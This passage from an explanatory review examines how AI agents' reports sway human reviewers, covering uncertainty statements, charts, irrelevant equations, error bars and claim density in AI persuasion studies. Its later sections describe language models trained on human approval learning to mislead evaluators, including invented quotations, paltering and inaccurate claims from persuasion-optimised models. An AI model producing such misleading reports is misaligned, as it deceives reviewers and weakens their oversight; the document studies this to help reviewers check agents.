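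Agents often test both models on the same questions, and then the formula for independent scores no longer applies. What matters is how often the models disagree. Let b be the number of questions that only the new model got right, and c the number that only the old one got right. Then

SE of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The earlier scores of 83.4% and 80.6% could also have come from two models answering the same 500 questions, with the new model getting 14 more right. If only the new model was right on 24 questions and only the old model was right on 10, the 95% interval for the new model's lead runs from 0.5 to 5.1 points, and it is probably better. If those counts were 54 and 40, the interval runs from −1.0 to 6.6 points, and the new model may not be better. The headline scores are the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs the results for each question to tell the cases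 apart.

All these margins cover only the luck of which questions were chosen for the test. They leave out differences between training runs, leaked test items and any gain from picking the best of several runs. They also assume that the questions are independent, which wouldn't be true if the hospital's test set included many appointments by the same patients. So "83.4% ± 3.3" can also mislead readers who take 3.3 points as the largest possible error.

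### Whether admitting uncertainty costs credibility

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that compared messages with and without a statement of uncertainty, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies had found no significant effect. The overall result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws. This may reassure people who publish statistics and worry that a margin of error will make them look less trustworthy.

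The other studies are weaker evidence. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), 18 of the 28 included some uncertainty in the version meant to be certain, such as the word "about" or "maybe", which would shrink any real difference between the versions. Most of the studies also used fictitious messages with no real communicator, so participants had no existing opinion of the communicator to revise.

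Opposite reactions to stated uncertainty may also cancel out. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* suggests that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but less competent, at least to some people.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) combined four of their own experiments and found that stating uncertainty lowered trust in the numbers, as distinct from trust in their source, by 0.34 standard deviations. When they gave the uncertainty as a range around the figure, the drop was only 0.15. At that size, about 56% of the people who saw no uncertainty trusted the figure more than the average person who saw a range did, compared with 50% if the range had no effect.

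*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports on 10,519 people who read COVID-19 statistics. Giving a numeric range slightly lowered trust in the number and didn't affect trust in the source. Saying that the number was uncertain, without saying by how much, could lower both. An agent that writes "these results should be interpreted with caution" tells the reviewer less than one that writes "±3.3 points", and may also lose more credibility.

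Research on science communication has found similar results. Across 71 experiments with 62,895 participants, ranges and other technical statements of uncertainty had no significant effect on credibility, and admissions that knowledge was incomplete raised it very slightly (by 0.09 standard deviations). Technical statements made attitudes towards the subject a little less favourable, but only three experiments measured this.

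Stating uncertainty can slightly lower readers' trust in a number, but the common fear that it also lowers their trust in the source is mostly wrong. The small loss of trust in the number is often appropriate. A reviewer who took a bare "83.4%" to be accurate to the decimal place should trust it less after learning that the margin of error is 3.3 points.

The average effect also hides differences between readers. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one with 601 Americans on whether COVID-19 vaccines are linked to a facial paralysis, and one with 1,001 on whether hurricanes have become more frequent. Participants gave their own views, then read evidence pointing one way or the other, with or without an explanation of why it was uncertain. Including the uncertainty lowered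 trust in the evidence among people who already agreed with it and raised trust among those who disagreed. In the hurricane experiment, trust depended strongly on prior belief when the message left out the uncertainty, but hardly at all when the uncertainty was included.

Averaging the two groups would hide both effects, which may be one reason so many studies find no effect. Earlier experiments on topics such as immigration and unemployment did not find that the effect depended on prior beliefs, though Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in those experiments may not have been controversial enough. If the 2025 result extends to agent reports, a manager hoping for a better model will trust a hedged report less than an unhedged one, and a sceptical colleague will trust it more. But their trust ratings might not predict what they come to believe, since some participants in the experiments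 moved their beliefs towards the uncertainty even though they had rated the hedged message as less trustworthy.

There is less evidence on uncertainty stated by an AI, and it is mixed. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 gig drivers a tool that estimated their earnings for each hour of the week and recommended when to work. Some drivers saw single estimates, and others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. The ranges raised trust, although the researchers had predicted they would lower it by drawing attention to the tool's errors. One plausible reason is that actual earnings fall inside a range much more often than they match a single figure. Hedged wording also made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they didn't trust it much, which may not be an improvement.

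*Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij, 2025) reports an experiment in which showing users how certain the chatbot was did not significantly change their trust in it. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot?* describes a study of 24 people, who generally found confident answers more credible, though some lost trust when the chatbot sounded too sure and couldn't back up its answer. Both studies concern trust and willingness to rely on a tool, not how people check its output.

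Most experiments also measure trust straight after people read the message, before they can learn whether it was right. But in a randomised trial by Batteux and colleagues, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, participants read a vaccine announcement and then learned that the vaccine was less effective than announced. Some had read an announcement that gave effectiveness as a single figure, and others had read one that gave a range and explained the uncertainty. According to the summary in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025), trust in the government representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had been told about the uncertainty at the start.

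A reviewer who works with the same agent for months will see many of its figures tested against later results. Suppose the hospital's new model classifies 89% of appointments correctly in its first month. If the agent had reported only "91.4%", the reviewer might conclude that its figures run high. If it had reported "91.4%, probably between 89% and 94%", she could see that the result was within the stated range.

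## Charts, formulas and the appearance of science

In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that adding a chart with no new information to a short text about a new drug raised the share of readers who believed in the drug from 67.7% to 96.6%. In their abstract, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Charts Are Persuasive*, they attribute the effect to people associating charts with science, rather than to charts being easier to understand or remember. Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* describes a control version that repeated the numbers in the text, which makes repetition alone a less likely explanation. The effect was larger among people with a strong belief in science, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Just Seeing Charts And Graphs Makes Drug Claims More Credible* (2014).

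The hospital agent's bar chart is of the same kind, since it only redraws two percentages already in the report. If Tal and Wansink were right, an agent could make almost any report more convincing just by adding such a chart.

### Replications of the chart experiment

In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) repeated the experiment four times on two crowdsourcing platforms, with 623 people in total. The text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less.

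Participants had rated the drug's effectiveness on a short numerical scale, and statisticians disagree about how to analyse such ratings. Kay and Dragicevic, in *A Multiverse Reanalysis of Likert-Type Responses*, therefore ran nine analyses on the same data. In all nine, the first three experiments showed no difference, and in the fourth the text alone was clearly more persuasive (p = 0.00013 on a simple t-test).

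Each replication had only 60 to 90 people per group, so any one of them could have missed a small effect. But the original effect was much larger. The rise from 67.7% to 96.6% is a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations on the standard bell curve, while a comparison of two groups of 75 has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations. The replications used a rating, whereas the original result was a percentage of believers, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but an effect of that size should have been obvious on either measure.

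Dragicevic and Jansen also tested whether participants understood the drug's effect. The chart seems to have improved their understanding, though probably very little, and it added more to understanding than to persuasion. A redundant chart in an agent's report may therefore do slightly more good than harm.

The journal doesn't appear to have retracted the original paper. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, the paper's entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one failed replication and mentions no retraction. Wansink's other work is a further reason for caution. Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* (2018) covers his retractions of other papers and a BuzzFeed investigation into how he manipulated data to get results that would appeal to the media. Critics have also found many errors in his publications and objected to his practice of choosing hypotheses after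 seeing the results. None of this proves that the chart experiment was wrong, and the four replications are much better evidence on that question.

### An irrelevant equation

Tal and Wansink reported that formulas had a similar effect, but the four replications didn't test this. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) provides better evidence on formulas. Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by mathematics.

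Eriksson recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. He had adapted the equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

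The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, but the effect depended on the reader's field. The intervals in the table follow from the averages and standard deviations that Eriksson reports.

| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
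| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Eriksson concludes that the effect was absent among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. That conclusion is too strong for medicine, because the sample of 16 people is too small to rule out an effect as large as the one in the humanities. Even in mathematics and science, the data are consistent with a gain of up to about 3 points.

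Experience of reading research didn't protect people, since those who had read over 100 reports were no less impressed by the equation than those who had read 10 to 100. The ability to tell that the equation is nonsense seems to matter instead, although Eriksson didn't test this directly, and people with technical degrees may differ from the others in some other way. If he is right, an engineer would be hard to impress with a spurious formula in an agent's report, but a hospital manager who has read reports for twenty years might still be impressed.

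The effect is also modest, because individual ratings varied so much that 4.7 points is only about 0.2 standard deviations. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

### Neuroscience wording and brain images

Researchers have done far more work on another sign of science, irrelevant information about the brain. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) had people read descriptions of psychological findings and rate an explanation of each. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Some of each also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the explanation. For example, one of the findings people read about was that those who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, and the version with neuroscience added that brain scans had linked the effect to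 circuitry in the frontal lobe.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) recount in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* that the original study tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included it.

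This effect has held up in replications. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, combined five replications using bad explanations with the original study and found that neuroscience raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.23 to 0.57). Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that length and neuroscience each made explanations more satisfying independently, so extra length would not fully explain the appeal of neuroscience.

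McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that readers rated the reasoning in a news article more highly when a brain image accompanied it. In their first experiment, as described in Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, 156 students read articles with a brain image, a bar graph or no picture. The researchers included the bar graph because they considered it too familiar to impress anyone, and articles with brain images were rated more highly than those with bar graphs. So even the original study gave little reason to think that ordinary charts make reasoning much more convincing.

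Michael and colleagues tried to build on this result, failed to reproduce it, and then ran ten replications with 1,971 people. They used the experiment in which McCabe and Castel had found their largest effect. Participants read an article claiming that brain scans can detect lies and rated their agreement on a four-point scale. In the original, a brain image had raised agreement by 0.26 points. When Michael and colleagues pooled the original data with their own, the effect was 0.07 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. One possible reason the effects of words and pictures differ is that the article already discussed neuroscience, so the image added little.

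Larger reviews of this research support the distinction. Across 60 experiments with about 13,000 observations, irrelevant neuroscience made lay readers' judgements more favourable by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and text had more effect than images. The true average may be lower, because small studies that found nothing seem to have gone unpublished. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations when experimenters asked about quality, satisfaction or understanding, but only 0.09 when they asked whether people were convinced. The reviewers noticed this difference after looking at the data, so it needs confirming. It matters here because accepting a report is closer to being convinced by it than to finding it satisfying.

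In one of the 60 experiments, neuroscience content raised people's sense of how well they understood a study by 0.94 standard deviations. It did not make the study more convincing or affect whether they spotted a flaw in it. This effect could still lead a reviewer to accept more bad reports if she stops checking once she feels she understands.

Evidence conflicts on whether irrelevant neuroscience makes people worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. In the original study, it made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts, which narrowed the gap between good and bad. Väth and colleagues saw something similar in lectures over 15 years, where 887 students each rated one version of the same explanation from −2 to 2. Without neuroscience, the good version scored 0.87 points more than the bad one. With it, the gap was only 0.21, mostly because the good version was less satisfying.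 But the lectures tested only one explanation, and results varied a lot between years. In their preregistered online study, 430 people rated explanations of 18 findings. Neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise and didn't significantly change the gap between good and bad, so its effect was closer to making people more generous towards all explanations than to impairing their judgement.

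A convincing demonstration can persuade people more than a picture can. In *Empirical neuroenchantment*, Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014) showed students a crudely built fake brain scanner and used a magic trick to make it seem to read their thoughts. Most of the students believed it, including advanced undergraduates in neuroscience and psychology. They were judging by more than appearances, though, because the machine seemed to have just read their thoughts correctly.

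### Charts that distort the quantity

A chart can also mislead by making a difference look bigger or smaller than it is, and that doesn't require the reader to be in awe of science. One way to do it is to cut off the bottom of the axis. Readers judge a bar by its length, so two bars for values a and b on an axis that starts at s will show an apparent ratio of

(a − s) / (b − s)

The hospital's new model scored 91.4% and its old one 87.9%.

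| Axis starts at | New model's bar compared with the old one's |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 times as long |
| 50% | 1.09 times as long |
| 80% | 1.4 times as long |
| 85% | 2.2 times as long |
| 87% | 4.9 times as long |

These charts are all labelled correctly, and a reviewer who reads the axis can recover the true figures. At a glance, however, the last chart makes the new model look about five times as good. The chart would look just as impressive if the hospital had tested the models on too few appointments to tell them apart.

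Starting the axis at zero isn't always the fairest choice either. If the same results are drawn as error rates, 8.6% against 12.1%, the new model's bar is 29% shorter even with the axis starting at zero. The accuracy chart is more useful to a reviewer who cares about the share of appointments the model gets right, and the error chart to one who cares about how many mistakes it would remove. An agent that picks one has made a choice that the reviewer may not notice.

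Error bars cause a subtler problem. They can show how precisely researchers know an average, or how much individual cases vary around it. A confidence interval does the first and a prediction interval does the second. With n independent cases and a standard deviation of σ, the approximate 95% ranges are

confidence interval: average ± 1.96 σ/√n

prediction interval: average ± 1.96 σ

Collecting more data shrinks the first range towards nothing but leaves the second about the same.

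*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested how people respond when shown either the uncertainty in an estimated average or the variation in individual outcomes. Participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther over ice, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. The standard deviation was about 15 metres for both boulders, so the special one raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 57%. Renting it was worth about 18 Ice Dollars to someone trying to maximise average winnings.

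The charts summarised 1,000 slides of each boulder. Confidence intervals reached about 1 metre either side of the averages, so the two boulders' results looked completely separate. Prediction intervals reached 30 metres either side and overlapped almost entirely. The table shows how the confidence interval chart would change with more data if the special boulder's advantage stayed the same.

| Slides of each boulder | Confidence interval around each average | Chance that the special boulder wins |
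|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±3.0 metres | 57% |
| 1,000 | ±0.9 metres | 57% |
| 10,000 | ±0.3 metres | 57% |

In the first experiment, which had 1,743 participants who passed an attention check, people who saw confidence intervals overestimated the special boulder's effect and offered more for it than people who saw prediction intervals. However, the two charts also had different axes, running from 99 to 105 metres for the confidence intervals and from 70 to 130 for the prediction intervals. To separate the effect of the axis from that of the error bars, a second experiment drew the confidence intervals on the wider axis. This reduced people's errors, but prediction intervals and animations of individual slides reduced them further, so both the narrow axis and the type of error bar had contributed.

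A confidence interval can be the right thing to show, but readers need to know what it covers, whether it appears in a chart or a sentence. Suppose an agent tests two versions of a support chatbot on 1,000 conversations each, and customer ratings average 60 for the old version and 64 for the new one, with the same spread as the boulders. A company choosing one version for all its customers mainly needs to know which is better on average, so the confidence interval is appropriate. But a manager who expects nearly every customer to notice an improvement would be badly wrong. If she picked one conversation from each version at random, the one from the old version would have the higher rating 43% of the time.

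Expertise may protect readers less well against misreading error bars than against irrelevant neuroscience. Hofman and colleagues cite a study in which most of the psychologists, neuroscientists and medical researchers tested didn't understand how the overlap of error bars relates to statistical significance. Readers also often can't tell what the bars show. In a review of articles that *Nature Methods* published in 2012, 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation. With 1,000 cases, a bar showing the standard deviation is about 32 times as long as one showing the standard error.

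### Charts and diagrams from AI systems

Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, asked 20 people with no training in data analysis to explore a dataset about films or cars with ChatGPT. Over 60 sessions, ChatGPT produced 178 charts, which had an average of 1.89 design flaws each. The researchers counted 50 truncated axes and 70 cases of missing units. They judged 22 charts impossible to interpret and another 20 barely useful. ChatGPT didn't identify any of those 42 charts as a problem, though it often suggested an optional improvement.

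Participants rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. Eight of them linked their trust to how clear the charts looked. One called the charts "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", though they had 2.4 flaws on average. Eight participants also voiced doubts about ChatGPT, but the researchers found only three attempts to verify data. These were mostly requests for ChatGPT to explain its own methods or equations, which is a weak check.

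Most of these flaws didn't lead to a false conclusion. Participants wrote down three to five insights per session, or 180 to 300 in all, and only 11 were factually wrong. Ten of the 11 came from charts that were flawed or hard to read, and none had been copied from ChatGPT's text. The number of flaws applies only to one chatbot and two datasets, and may change quickly as models improve.

Even a perfect chart wouldn't have revealed some problems. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and revenues that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other. Both charts' axes were correct, so a reviewer would have to know how ChatGPT had combined the data to see the difference.

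People with more expertise can be misled too. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) studied 14 practitioners, eight of whom rated themselves as experts on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. The practitioners questioned knowledge graphs through LinkQ, a system that uses a language model to turn a question into a database query. LinkQ also displays a diagram of the stage it has reached and another of the query's structure. The researchers deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

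Researchers testing LinkQ warned participants about errors, demonstrated one, and put caution icons in the interface. Participants still often trusted wrong answers, and some invented reasons to believe them. When LinkQ wrongly found no security flaws in Google Chrome, one participant reasoned that a browser with so much support probably had none. Experts studied the query diagram carefully and tended to believe the answer if the diagram matched the query they would have written. One expert was certain, even before running the query, that the answer would be right.

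These experts checked rather than deferred, but they overestimated what the check could catch. A diagram of the query can show that the system has misunderstood the question, but a sensible-looking query may still return a wrong answer. The diagram of stages is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that a step took place, not whether it went well. In the checking model, participants seem to have overestimated d, the chance that a check would find an error. A flow chart of the analysis in an agent's report could have the same effect.

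Li and colleagues had no comparison group without diagrams, so they can't show that the diagrams caused the trust. They infer that from what participants said while working. All the participants preferred to read the results in a table, and none relied on the graph. Half also followed links to sources to confirm answers, which the system made easy. The diagrams may have prompted useful checks as well as false confidence.

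Tables can inspire misplaced trust too. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a food-science chatbot that showed its evidence in two plain tables, and watched five graduate students try to verify its answers. They saw students trust the structured evidence too much. The study is too small to prove much, but it suggests that neatly arranged evidence can reassure people even without a diagram.

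### How firm the evidence is

| Effect | Strength of the evidence | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant neuroscience wording makes explanations more satisfying | Established, but small | Mostly lay readers; weak or absent in experts |
| A brain image makes a claim more convincing | Doubtful; close to zero in ten replications | Lay readers |
| A redundant chart makes a claim more convincing | Doubtful; four failed replications | Lay readers |
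| An irrelevant equation raises the rated quality of research | Plausible, from one experiment | People with postgraduate degrees; no clear effect in technical fields |
| Confidence intervals make effects look larger than prediction intervals do | Well supported, by two large experiments from one team | Lay readers |
| Clear charts or diagrams raise trust in wrong AI output | Suggestive; no comparison groups | Novices and practitioners |

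For a reviewer with technical training, distortion is probably a bigger danger than the appearance of science. People who know the subject seem less easily swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, and perhaps by irrelevant equations, but researchers misread error bars even in their own fields. Distortion is also easier to correct, because it takes a reviewer only seconds to check where the axis starts and ask what the error bars represent.

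## Persuasion by the number of factual claims

Eriksson's equation and the redundant charts were each a single addition to a text. An agent can also fill a report with dozens of ordinary figures, and the quantity might persuade a reviewer even if no single figure would. Most of the evidence on this comes from political conversations. Earlier researchers studied whether numerical evidence is especially persuasive at all.

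### Statistics and stories

A campaign for a vaccine might give the share of infections it prevents, or tell the story of one person who went without it. A 1997 meta-analysis of 15 investigations found statistics slightly more persuasive than stories, with a correlation (r) of 0.101 between the type of evidence and persuasion. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. A 2023 meta-analysis of 65 comparisons, with 13,113 participants, found no significant difference (r = 0.016, 95% interval −0.014 to 0.045).

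Even the 1997 result is small. An r of 0.101 means the type of evidence accounted for about 1% of the variation in persuasion. A randomly chosen reader of the statistics would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the story about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the type of evidence made no difference. An r of 0.016 corresponds to about 51%.

The averages also cover different situations. In the 2023 analysis, stories did better in health messages that promoted prevention. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on conditions such as whether the message had a local angle. So the evidence gives little support to a general claim that numbers persuade better than stories.

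Agents rarely have to choose between statistics and examples, and a report might give both an error rate and one striking failure. If the results on intentions carry over to such reports, the single failure could do more than the error rate to stop a manager from switching models.

### Claim density in political conversations

Claim density is the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines it in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing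 to the participant's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals moved opinions less than that instruction did.

The researchers then had GPT-4o count the factual claims in each conversation. On a sample of messages, its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87). Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, though the correlation is very uncertain (r = 0.76, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, a less uncertain estimate (0.23 to 0.38). Across all experimental conditions, claim density explained 44% of the variability in persuasive effects.

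Because the researchers assigned strategies at random, we can conclude that the instruction to supply facts made the model more persuasive. But the same instruction could also have made the claims more relevant or changed the model's tone, so the result doesn't prove that the number of claims was responsible.

The instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. A model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with the professionals' ratings.

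| Model | Accurate claims when told to supply facts | Accurate claims with other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Optimising for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind, and used it to pick the best of 12 or more candidates. With open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and added about one claim to each, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy and training, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

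The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to make facts up didn't make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But across the experiments, conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. Perhaps the false claims appear because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of ones it can state accurately.

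### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. AI moved opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters with the AI that had beaten them, and by limiting some of the AI models to replies about as short and slow as a debater's. The claim count below for the coached debaters is an estimate based on the finding that coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%.

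| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | 4.2 points less |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 5 | 4.1 points less |

Restricting the AI's output removed its entire advantage over the coached debaters. This effect is causal because participants were randomly assigned to the restricted AI. But the restriction changed the length of replies, their speed and the number of claims at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered.

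The evidence that factual claims in particular increase persuasion is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

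The table suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or had some other advantage that made up for making fewer.

Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05). The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months, but that would not help a reviewer who accepts a report the same afternoon.

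### Fewer claims without less persuasion

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed the content of the AI's messages more directly. They had an AI argue with people about a conspiracy theory each person believed. An AI that could use evidence lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, while one told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments lowered it by only 3.8.

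In another condition, the researchers told the AI to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. This halved the number of words and cut the average number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the longer version. If each claim added 0.30 points of persuasion, as in the 2025 political experiments, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points less persuasion to 6.9 points more, so a 2.6-point reduction looks unlikely.

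This comparison is rough, because conspiracy theories aren't policy issues, and Costello and colleagues designed the experiment to detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more. The brief version also kept most of its evidence-based argument and cut mainly the friendly remarks. Still, the result suggests that some relevant evidence matters a great deal, but that adding more may eventually make little difference.

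### Training on human approval

Training might push an ordinary agent to persuade its reviewer, even if nobody tells it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that score well. If the raters can't spot an error, a wrong answer that looks right scores as well as a right one.

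Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens by having people judge answers that small language models gave before and after such training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and earned more for correct judgements. They could consult the passage or run the program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

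| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage, scoring model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions on a passage, scoring model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training also raised the overall approval rate by 6 to 14 points, while the answers became hardly any more correct. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on the passages after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic figures. The evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

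*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on how often ordinary training would have this effect. It reports that the original study's code cut the passages so short that the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions, and that the scoring model didn't see the passages at all. The model being trained could therefore learn only to make its answers sound correct.

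Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the score no longer improved while accuracy fell. They didn't rerun the other setups or the human evaluations. The original researchers defended the missing passage as realistic because human raters often can't read everything either.

The criticism concerns how the model came to write misleading answers, so it doesn't undo the finding that evaluators accepted more of them. Together, the two papers suggest that training on approval is most dangerous when evaluators can't see the evidence. That could easily happen with agents if evaluators score a finished report without opening the logs.

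*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF made evaluators more satisfied and models more misleading. On one benchmark, unverified claims rose by 55.6% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by 57.8%. On two others, both rose by about 4% to 9%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

### A report with forty figures

Participants in the political experiments had no duty to check anything, and they were forming opinions on issues such as immigration, which facts alone rarely settle. They were also in a conversation, which was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message in the 2025 experiments. A reviewer reads a report, can ask for the data and may have to answer for a mistake. How far factual claims shift political opinions is therefore a poor guide to how many more reports a reviewer would accept because of such claims.

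Accepting a report is also an action, and facts seem to affect attitudes and actions differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the first of two experiments, models that concentrated on facts raised support for the petition more than other models (0.20 against 0.07 standard deviations), but had about the same effect on signing (12 against 13 percentage points). This is only partly reassuring, because many people who agree with a petition never get round to signing it, whereas a reviewer who believes a report has little reason not to accept it.

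Expertise and access to sources may help reviewers avoid being swayed by the number of citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), general users preferred AI answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as ones that supported its claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices that researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions. The researchers could open the cited sources, and they tended to prefer answers with fewer citations, drawn from a wider range of sources. Neither study varied citations at random, and the two sets of questions differed, so expertise may not explain the contrast.

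Knowing what a source is trying to do also seems to help. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that used facts to argue for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points when participants got no warning and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. When participants also saw its instructions to persuade them, the effect fell to 6.3 points. But the experiment didn't test whether those participants got better at telling true claims from false ones or just discounted everything. A reviewer who discounted everything would reject more good reports too.

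The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment are the closest match to a reviewer, since they had the evidence, had to judge the answers and had a financial reason to get it right. They still accepted many wrong answers, probably in part because three minutes isn't enough to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words.

Extra figures also increase the time a reviewer needs to check a whole report. If she needs three minutes to trace each figure to the agent's log, ten figures take half an hour and forty take two hours. If each figure independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a report with ten figures has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with forty has about a 33% chance. In half an hour, she can check every figure in the short report but only a quarter of those in the long one.

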